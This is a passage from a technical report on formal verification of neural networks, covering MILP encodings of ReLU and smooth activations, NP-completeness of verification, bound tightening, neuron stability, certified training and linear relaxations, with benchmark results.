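The theorem also shows why the big-M encoding needs the bounds l and u. Without limits on z, the graph of a ReLU consists of two rays, one flat and one diagonal. By the theorem, a MILP can describe an unbounded set only if there is a non-zero vector r that can be added to any point of the set to give another point of the set. For points far out on the diagonal ray, this is only possible if r is diagonal. But adding a diagonal vector to a point far out on the flat ray moves it off the graph, so no MILP can describe a ReLU over an unlimited range.

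### Why a curve has no encoding

The curve of tanh between −2 and 2 contains no straight segment, so the only polytopes that fit inside it are single points. A finite number of points can't cover the curve, so by the theorem tanh has no exact encoding. The same argument applies to the sigmoid.

A more direct argument shows that a MILP with d whole-number variables can capture at most 2ᵈ points of the tanh curve where z is positive, if all its solutions lie on that part of the curve. Ten such variables can therefore capture at most 1,024 points. The argument is based on the midpoint lemma, which Lubin, Zadik and Vielma (2017) use in *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* to rule out encodings. Each whole number is either even or odd, which gives 2ᵈ possible patterns. If the MILP covered more than 2ᵈ points, two of them would have the same pattern. The average of those two solutions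 would also have whole numbers in the right places and satisfy all the linear inequalities, so the midpoint between the two points would be a solution as well. But tanh bends downwards where z is positive, so this midpoint lies below the curve, which contradicts the assumption that all solutions lie on it.

The argument uses only the fact that the average of two allowed points is also allowed. This is true of all convex constraints, including the quadratic ones that limit straight-line distance, so a solver that accepts these quadratic constraints can't encode tanh exactly either.

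Exact encodings therefore need piecewise-linear activations, but these don't have to be ReLUs. Huchette and colleagues list several others, including replacements for tanh and the sigmoid. Hard tanh clips z to between −1 and 1, and the hard sigmoid clips z + ½ to between 0 and 1. The following table applies the same test to common operations, assuming bounded inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines most of these operations.

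| Operation | What it computes | MILP encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | exact |
| Max-pool | the largest of several values | exact |
| Hard tanh, hard sigmoid | z or z + ½, clipped | exact |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | approximate only |
| tanh | (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) | approximate only |
| GELU | z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z | approximate only |
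| SwiGLU | a · sigmoid(a) · b, where a and b are affine functions of the layer's input | approximate only |
| Softmax | the exponential of each score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials | approximate only |
| Layer normalisation | each value minus the mean of its layer, divided by the layer's standard deviation | approximate only |
| Product of two variables | a · b | approximate only, unless one of them is always 0 or 1 |

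The product of two variables a and b is not piecewise linear, because it equals a² when a = b. If one factor can only be 0 or 1, the graph has two linear pieces and the product can be encoded exactly. Batch normalisation becomes an affine map after training, but layer normalisation does not, because it recomputes the mean and spread for every input.

A smooth function at the end of a network often doesn't prevent exact verification. Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a verifier that checks only which class scores highest can ignore it. A final sigmoid exceeds 0.9 exactly when its pre-activation exceeds ln 9, or about 2.197, so the verifier can check the pre-activation instead. Neither shortcut works for a smooth function in the middle of the network.

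### What finiteness buys

Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program (LP). For the small network, when z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the problem is to maximise x₁ + x₂ over the square, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. An LP solver finds the optimum, 2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Solving the other three cases in the same way and taking the largest answer gives the true maximum.

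A search through the cases therefore ends after at most 2ⁿ linear programs, which makes a verifier for ReLU networks complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that, as a consequence, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem if the number of neurons with piecewise-linear activations stays below a fixed limit.

A tanh neuron has no linear states, because the function is curved on every interval, however small. Splitting its input range therefore cannot reduce exact verification to a finite set of linear programs.

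### The price: NP-completeness

The number of cases can double with each neuron, and no known method avoids this kind of growth for all ReLU networks. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

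Katz and colleagues published a proof of this along with Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it. One half has to show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. But they didn't show that some counterexample must be short enough to write down, and a real number can have endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which linear piece each neuron is on. Given this list, a computer can check for a counterexample by solving a linear program. This works for any piecewise-linear activation. It also fills the original gap, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one of limited length.

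The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP. The usual way is to translate a problem already proved NP-complete into a question about a network. Katz and colleagues chose 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. Sälzer and Lange's example has four variables and three clauses:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

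The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not X" becomes 1 − x. Each clause gets one ReLU neuron, which computes 1 minus the sum of the clause's three terms:

- c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
- c₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- c₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

A neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if the clause is true. The output y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ therefore reaches 1 only if all three clauses are true.

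This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a property can normally only restrict them to the range between. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a small ε. But every x from 0 to 1 satisfies this condition, including ½, so it excludes nothing. They corrected the mistake in a longer version of their paper, and Sälzer and Lange give another correction. A third, from Manino and colleagues, is the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. The left side equals x up to ½ and 1 − x from there on, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

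The SAT ReLU benchmark in the annual verification competition turns this construction into test problems. A second output, y₂, sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses, so the largest networks can have 700 hidden neurons in a single layer.

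The benchmark is meant to catch wrong answers, which requires knowing the right ones in advance. For a similar collection, Manino and colleagues make a formula with a solution by picking the solution first and adding only random clauses that agree with it. To make one without a solution, they start from the contradiction "X₁ and not X₁" and repeatedly replace a clause C with two clauses, "C or X" and "C or not X", where X is a variable not in C. The two new clauses are both true only when C is true, so the formula remains a contradiction but becomes harder to recognise as one.

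Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). But these results concern the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu networks were.

### Smooth activations and Tarski's question

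It is unclear whether a complete verifier can exist for smooth activations. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons and logic. Tarski's exponential function problem is whether such an algorithm exists when statements can also include the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as open since the 1950s.

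They prove that the algorithm Tarski asked about exists if and only if some algorithm can decide every verification problem for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations. NLReLU is the function ln(1 + max(0, z)).

One direction is simple, because y = sigmoid(z) is equivalent to (eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ, which uses only addition, multiplication and the exponential. Tarski's algorithm, if it exists, could therefore decide any question about a sigmoid network. Similar equations cover the other activations.

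The other direction has to express multiplication and exponentials through activations alone. For x between 0 and 1, the proof uses the identity

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which a network can do, but taking logarithms requires NLReLU, an activation that is rare in practice. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a complete verifier might exist even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still lists the exact complexity of verification with smooth activations as an active research topic.

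Individual problems can still be easy. Suppose the small network has tanh neurons in place of its ReLUs, so that y = tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂). The tangent to tanh at z = 1 has a slope of about 0.42, and it lies on or above the curve for every z from −2 to 2. Each neuron's output is therefore at most tanh(1) + 0.42(z − 1). Adding the two limits gives

y ≤ 2·tanh(1) + 0.84(x₁ − 1) ≤ 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.52319.

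The network reaches this value at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it is the true maximum. One line per neuron is enough to prove that y ≤ 1.53.

The hard properties are those whose threshold is very close to the maximum. A verifier can avoid them by accepting a tolerance, so that its answer may be wrong only if the true maximum lies within some ε of the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, it might fail to verify y ≤ 1.5232, which holds by only about 0.00001. Isac and colleagues cite a result by Wenjie Ruan and colleagues that the problem with a tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks. Sälzer and Lange also criticise the hardness proof by Ruan's group, although they see no reason to doubt NP-completeness itself. If the result holds, a small tolerance reduces the worst-case difficulty of verifying smooth networks to that of ReLU networks. Accepting one is reasonable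 for most engineering purposes, since a property that holds so narrowly provides little safety margin.

### Ways round the requirement

One approach replaces the curve with a piecewise-linear function and proves a limit on the error. If straight lines join points on the curve, the error is at most the square of the spacing between the points times the largest second derivative, divided by 8. For tanh, that derivative is about 0.77. With a point every 0.5, each neuron is off by at most 0.024, and the output of the small tanh network by at most 0.048. Solving a MILP shows that the replacement network has a maximum of 1.523, so the original stays below 1.572, which is not enough to prove y ≤ 1.55. With a point every 0.25, the error bound falls to a quarter of its previous value and the proved limit falls to 1.536, which proves y ≤ 1.55.

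In a deeper network, later weights can magnify the error from earlier layers. The verifier can account for this by letting each neuron's output lie anywhere within the error limit of its piecewise-linear replacement. The MILP then covers everything the real network can do, and possibly more. As a result, the method cannot prove a property that holds by less than the accumulated error, and a counterexample is valid only if it also violates the property in the original network. The method also needs several binary variables per neuron (at least three if the points are 0.5 apart).

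Another approach uses no binary variables and bounds each curve with one straight line from above, as the tangent did, and another from below. This is fast and works for almost any operation, including products and softmax. However, the bounds can be too loose to settle whether the property holds, in which case the verifier returns "unknown".

A verifier can make the lines fit better by cutting a neuron's range [l, u] at some point p, drawing new lines for each part and treating the parts as separate cases. A single cut at zero removes all the error for a ReLU, but for tanh the error only shrinks with each cut and never disappears. The following table gives the total area between the upper and lower lines when z ranges from −2 to 2.

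| Range of z | ReLU | tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | 4 | 1.59 |
| Cut at 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Cut at −1, 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The tanh neuron starts with a smaller error, but one cut removes the ReLU's error entirely. With smooth activations, enough cuts will in principle prove any property that holds by a positive margin, but no number of cuts is guaranteed to prove one that holds with zero margin.

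Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built GenBaB, which applies branch-and-bound to almost any operation. Zero is no longer the obvious place to cut, so GenBaB has to choose a point. Before verification starts, it computes the cut that leaves the smallest total area for each of many possible ranges and stores the results in a lookup table. This is done only once per network and takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for the most complicated networks tested.

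GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to cut. Calculating the effect of every cut would be too slow, so it estimates how much each one would improve the bound on the network's output, using linear bounds it stored during its first pass through the network.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on robustness properties of CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 1/255. They left out images that simple linear bounds could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, and set a limit of 300 seconds for each remaining property. The table gives the number of properties proved out of 100.

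| Network | Without splitting | GenBaB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 neurons | 28 | 58 |
| tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 |

Most of the improvement on the sine network came from choosing better which neurons to split. Shi and colleagues proved only 9 properties when they cut every range in the middle and chose neurons by a rule adapted from ReLU networks. Their own selection rule raised this to 56, and the lookup table added another 4.

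Splitting helped little when the first bounds were very loose. On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 tanh neurons, GenBaB proved 65 properties, the same number as without splitting, although an attack had found no counterexample to 94. Shi and colleagues suspect that this is because the network was not trained for robustness.

GenBaB can also handle properties that contain nonlinear equations. One test combined a network that plans the output of power stations with equations for the grid that contain sines and products. An attack refuted one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved only 16.

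The last option is a general-purpose mixed-integer nonlinear solver, such as SCIP, which accepts h = tanh(z) as an equation. Such solvers also enclose each curve between simpler functions and split the ranges of variables, and they stop when the upper and lower bounds on the objective are within a tolerance of each other. They can combine a network with almost any other equations, which is useful in engineering models. But like GenBaB, they are not exact, and they usually lack the fast layer-by-layer bounds that dedicated verifiers compute on graphics processors.

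### Choosing an architecture for verifiability

An exact MILP requires piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU. Neural network verification in general does not, although it is often said to require ReLUs. GenBaB, for example, has produced proofs for sigmoid and GELU networks.

Current methods work best on ReLUs. Some evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' tests on small vision transformers, which contain softmax and products as well as ReLUs. On one of these networks, the verifier proved 1 property without splitting, 47 when it split only the ReLUs, and 49 when it could split everything. In the power station test, splitting only the ReLUs proved 21 of the 22 true properties. In both cases, splitting the ReLUs gave nearly all the benefit, even though much of the computation was in other operations.

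Choosing ReLU for verification probably does little harm to an ordinary feed-forward network's performance. Sigmoids were once the usual choice, and Huchette and colleagues attribute the switch to ReLU partly to experiments in 2010 and 2011 in which it performed competitively. A team that trains a small controller or classifier today would probably use ReLU anyway. If the output must stay within limits, as a steering command does, hard tanh can replace tanh and keep the encoding exact.

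Transformers would need much larger changes to become piecewise-linear. Replacing GELU with ReLU leaves softmax, layer normalisation and the products inside the attention layers, so the network still has no exact encoding. Removing those as well would mean designing and training a different kind of model. For such networks, accepting approximate bounds makes more sense than giving up the architecture.

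Changing the activation after training is riskier than choosing it before training. If a team trains a network with tanh and then verifies a copy with hard tanh, the proof applies only to the copy. The team must either deploy the copy, after checking that it still performs well, or prove a bound on how much the two networks' outputs can differ.

Even a pure ReLU network may be too hard to verify if many of its neurons are unstable, as Tjeng and colleagues found with MIPVerify. Piecewise-linear activations guarantee that a complete search will end, but its running time depends largely on how many neurons the verifier can prove stable before the search begins.

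## Bounding each neuron, and training networks that are easier to verify

A verifier uses a neuron's bounds, l and u, to tell whether the neuron is stable. If it isn't, the verifier also uses them as the constants in the neuron's four inequalities. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) points out that branch and bound works well on a network with few unstable neurons and a tight relaxation. Both depend on the bounds. Verifiers without binary variables also need l and u to draw the lines that enclose each ReLU.

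A verifier can also remove stable neurons from the network by deleting the inactive ones and merging the active ones into other layers. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) does this before verification starts, producing a smaller network of ReLU and affine layers that most verifiers can read. The smaller network matches the original only on the input set in question, so a property with a different input set needs its own reduction.

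### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to compute l and u is interval arithmetic, which passes a range for each value through the network one layer at a time:

1. For the lower bound on a pre-activation, take the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. For the upper bound, do the opposite.
2. Apply the ReLU to both bounds, which gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u).
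3. Use these output ranges as the input ranges of the next layer.

In the small network, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], so z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. Both h₁ and h₂ then lie in [0, 2], so y = h₁ + h₂ lies in [0, 4]. The bound y ≤ 4 is valid, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5.

The ranges of z₁ and z₂ are exact. The error comes from the last step, which adds the largest h₁ to the largest h₂. These cannot occur together, because h₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps only the two ranges, not the dependence of both neurons on the same x₂. The LP relaxation of the encoding used the same l and u and gave y ≤ 3, because it kept the equations that link z₁ and z₂ to the inputs.

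Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a network with no ReLUs has inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and takes the sum and difference of its two values in every layer. After two layers the values are (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so their true range is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at each layer and gives [−4, 4]. After ten layers the true range is [−32, 32] and the computed range is [−1,024, 1,024], which is 32 times too wide. ReLUs don't prevent this, since large biases could keep every neuron active and later layers could subtract the biases.

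Interval arithmetic is still useful because it takes little more computation than running the network twice. It is also exact for the first layer when the input set is a box. For later layers, linear bound propagation, the subject of the next section, takes more computation but tracks some of the dependencies between neurons.

### Tightening bounds by optimisation

A verifier can get tighter bounds by treating each neuron as a small verification problem. It minimises the neuron's pre-activation to get l and maximises it to get u, subject to the constraints for all the earlier layers. This takes two LPs per neuron with the relaxed constraints, or two MILPs with the exact encoding. The verifier has to work through the layers in order because each layer's bounds depend on those of the layers before it.

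Suppose the small network had another layer, with a neuron whose pre-activation is z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 2.5. This neuron is always inactive, because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, but only the exact method shows this.

| Method | Range of z₃ | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | [−2.5, 1.5] | unstable |
| LP | [−2.5, 0.5] | unstable |
| MILP | [−2.5, −0.5] | stable (inactive) |

In an ACAS Xu network, 250 of the 300 neurons come after the first layer, so bounding them all takes 500 LPs before the verifier starts on the main problem. Using MILPs takes longer, because the problem for a neuron in the sixth layer can contain binary variables for all the unstable neurons in the first five. A verifier can save time by stopping a MILP early, since the solver's bound at that point is valid even if it isn't the best possible.

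It also makes sense to tighten bounds only where doing so could help. MIPVerify's progressive scheme, for example, moves to a slower method only if a neuron's sign is still uncertain. For z₃, it would try interval arithmetic, then an LP, and then a MILP. The MILP solver could stop as soon as its upper bound fell to zero, because the exact range of an inactive neuron doesn't matter.

Bounds can also improve during the search. When the verifier splits the problem into cases, each case covers fewer inputs, so the ranges are narrower. To test whether recomputing the bounds is worthwhile, Bunel and colleagues compared Planet, which builds its relaxation once, with a version of branch and bound that splits on neurons in the same way but recomputes every bound after each split. The recomputing version took 1.69 seconds per case on average, against 0.0015 seconds for Planet, although some of that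 gap may be because it was written in Python and Planet in C++. It still did significantly better on the ACAS Xu networks because it needed far fewer cases, but it was much slower than the other methods on a set of shallow networks that predict vehicle collisions.

Current tools use versions of the same idea that need less computation. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added one called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that are already settled and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. According to its developers' entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one task, verifying stability proofs for controllers.

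Knowledge about the input set can also tighten bounds. In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) verify networks that take a graph as input and, at each node, combine values from its neighbours. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of links. A plain interval bound does not use this limit, so it covers the worst possible set of neighbours. Hojny and colleagues start from the node's original neighbours and allow only as many changes as the attacker can make, which narrows the range in their small example from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. During the search, they tighten the bounds further using the links that the solver has already fixed. These changes let the open-source solver SCIP solve 266 more graph classification problems. On robust graphs, they also reduced SCIP's solving time from about 10 times that of the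 commercial solver Gurobi to 3 times.

### Dependencies between neurons

Bounds on individual neurons don't capture some useful relationships between pairs of neurons. For example, if x₁ in the small network is limited to [0.1, 1], both pre-activations range from −0.9 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at least 0.2, so the two neurons can't both be inactive. The solver can skip that combination if the MILP includes the constraint d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1.

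Botoeva and colleagues call this a dependency, which occurs when fixing the state of one unstable neuron determines the state of another. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all combinations of neuron states. To find dependencies within a layer, they set one neuron's pre-activation to zero and bound the other's, then swap the two. In the example, z₁ = 0 means x₂ = −x₁, so z₂ = 2x₁ is at least 0.2. Setting z₂ = 0 likewise gives z₁ ≥ 0.2. Both lower bounds are positive, so whenever one neuron is inactive the other must be active.

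Dependencies also occur between consecutive layers. For example, if a neuron computes z = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], then z lies in [−1, 2] and the neuron is unstable. But if the neuron that produces h₂ is inactive, then h₂ = 0 and z = h₁, which can't be negative, so the later neuron is active. Botoeva and colleagues prove that a verifier only has to look for dependencies within layers and between consecutive ones, because longer-range dependencies rule out nothing more.

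Their verifier, Venus, looks for dependencies while the MILP solver is running. Few exist at the start, but more appear as the solver fixes neurons and the remaining ranges narrow. A dependency found this way may hold only for the values the solver has fixed so far, so the constraint has to include them. If the solver had set d₅ = 1 when Venus found the dependency above, the constraint would be d₁ + d₂ ≥ d₅, which has no effect when d₅ = 0.

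Botoeva and colleagues tested the parts of Venus on 100 images with a digit classifier that has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They set ε to 0.05 and allowed an hour per image. The average covers only the images that every version solved.

| Version | Images solved | Average time | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big-M encoding only | 98 | 38 seconds | 13,555 seconds |
| With cuts from Anderson and colleagues | 100 | 36 seconds | 6,778 seconds |
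| With dependency constraints | 98 | 26 seconds | 9,729 seconds |
| With both, plus splitting of the input set | 100 | 27 seconds | 5,953 seconds |

Using dependencies reduced verification time by about a third on typical images, and the cuts helped with the two hardest. Searching for dependencies also takes time, and Venus worked best when it searched at only one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities. For ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, Botoeva and colleagues turned off the search and relied on splitting the input set.

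They also varied ε on the digit classifier from 0.01 to 0.2 and found that values between 0.05 and 0.07 were the hardest. The bounds are tight when ε is smaller, and when it is larger they are loose, but there are many counterexamples, which end the search early.

### Does instability itself make verification hard?

The MIPVerify experiments suggested that it does, but the networks they compared also differed in design and training. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), provide more direct evidence. Their tool, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons.

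ReluSplitter picks a neuron that is always active, with a pre-activation z between l and u, and chooses a number τ in that range. It replaces the neuron with three others:

- a = ReLU(z − τ)
- b = ReLU(τ − z)
- h = ReLU(a − b + τ)

If z is above τ, then b = 0 and a = z − τ. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. In both cases a − b + τ = z, so h is the output of the original neuron. But a and b are both unstable, because τ lies inside the range of z. (The full version also multiplies the inputs of a and b by constants, which h then cancels.)

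In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 ranges from 3 to 7, and τ is 4.5. The pre-activation of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5. The number of unstable neurons rises from two to four, and the number of combinations from 4 to 16. Half of the 16 never occur, because exactly one of a and b is active unless z = τ, but a verifier that treats the neurons separately doesn't exclude those combinations. The relaxation also gets looser. At z = 4.5 the true values of a and b are 0, but the LP allows each to be as high as 0.94, so h can be anywhere from 3.56 to 5.44, an error the original neuron didn't have.

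The new network is also larger, which alone could slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network, with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability. They started from problems the verifiers could solve quickly, to leave room for a slowdown. The table shows results for 41 problems about digit classifiers, with times relative to the original network. Marabou is an SMT verifier that succeeded Reluplex, and nnenum is a set-propagation verifier.

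| Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 | 1 |

Extra size alone made little difference, but extra instability made the average problem 6 to 13 times slower to solve. The medians are much lower because many problems were so easy that starting the program took most of the time. On harder problems, the time limit hides part of the effect. Li and Nguyen reran 55 image-classifier problems that had timed out, with a 20-minute limit, and solved only 7.

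The effect wasn't universal. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN was no slower on average, probably because it can split the five inputs instead of the neurons. On one set of residual networks, the control version alone made α,β-CROWN four times slower on average, so the shape of a network can matter too. Still, because the function, the property and the right answer were the same in every version, this is strong evidence that unstable neurons are a cause of difficulty and not just a sign of it. The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter problems, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones.

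### Training for stability

Training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) argues that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Training for stability adds a penalty for each unstable neuron. The exact range of a neuron over the box around a training image is too expensive to compute at every step, so the penalty has to use fast bounds l and u. For an unstable neuron, the product l·u is negative, so a suitable penalty is

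−tanh(1 + l·u).

This is close to 1 for a clearly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. With l = −2 and u = 2 it is 0.995, and with l = 0.5 and u = 3 it is −0.987. Because the function is smooth, training can reduce it gradually, whereas a plain count of unstable neurons would provide no useful gradient.

Too strong a penalty reduces accuracy. A network is affine over any box where all its neurons are stable, which limits how well it can fit its data. The stability also holds only for boxes of roughly the size used in training, so a verifier that uses a larger ε will find more unstable neurons.

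### Certified training and its cost

Interval-bound training puts the verifier's bound into the loss. For each training image, it runs interval arithmetic on the box around the image to get a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on every other score. It then computes the loss from these pessimistic scores instead of the real ones. To reduce this loss, training has to make the network robust and the intervals narrow, and narrower intervals leave fewer neurons whose range includes zero.

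The method also penalises violations that can't happen. In the small network, the true worst margin for y ≤ 2.5 is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Interval-bound training would keep changing the weights until the computed margin was positive, even though the property already holds. In a classifier, these unnecessary changes reduce accuracy.

Later certified training methods try to reduce this drawback. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, trains on a weighted average of a lower and an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The lower bound is the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, which may not be the worst input that exists. The upper bound comes from interval arithmetic, which overestimates the loss. A small weight on the upper bound usually allows better ordinary accuracy, but verifying the network then requires a stronger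 method than interval arithmetic.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, two of which appeared at the start of this report. For each network, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The last column adds the timeouts, which gives the highest value the true figure could have. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

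| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
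| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Classifiers trained without regard to robustness often exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best of the networks trained for verification is about ten percentage points less accurate. Training for ε = 8/255 reduces accuracy much further, but the resulting networks produce fewer timeouts, probably because the stronger pressure during training leaves less for the verifier to resolve.

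The wide network for ε = 2/255 has better ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. It isn't necessarily less robust, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the verifier ran out of time before it could narrow the range. Across the six networks, 2,994 properties timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time. Ladner and colleagues conclude that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

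## Replacing the exact problem with a linear relaxation

Some neurons stay unstable however tight their bounds are, so the exact encoding still needs binary variables for them. A linear relaxation removes these variables but gives a looser bound.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable neuron, with l negative and u positive, has the inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d and h ≤ z − l(1 − d). If d can take any value between 0 and 1, a short calculation eliminates it. Multiply the third inequality by −l (which is positive) and the fourth by u, then add them. The terms containing d cancel, leaving (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l). The relaxed neuron therefore satisfies

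- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The relaxed big-M encoding places no other constraints on z and h, because any values that satisfy these three inequalities also satisfy the original four with d = h/u. On a graph of h against z, the three inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along its two lower sides. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l).

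In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1. This is the limit that gave y ≤ 3 in the section on the exact encoding.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU that depends only on the input z and its bounds l and u. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by showing that the triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u.

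The relaxed problem is a linear program (LP) with a variable for every neuron. To check a classifier, a verifier would have to solve one LP for each image and each rival label. Wong and Kolter (2017) considered this impractical, so in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* they looked for a way to bound the LP's optimum without solving it.

### Passing linear bounds backwards

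Backward linear bound propagation puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ a·z, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works from the output to the input:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive, or its lower line if its weight is negative.
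3. Substitute the affine equation for each z, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then choose the largest value allowed for each input with a positive coefficient and the smallest for each input with a negative one.

A lower bound works the same way with the two lines swapped. For the small network, both weights are positive, so the upper bound is

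y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

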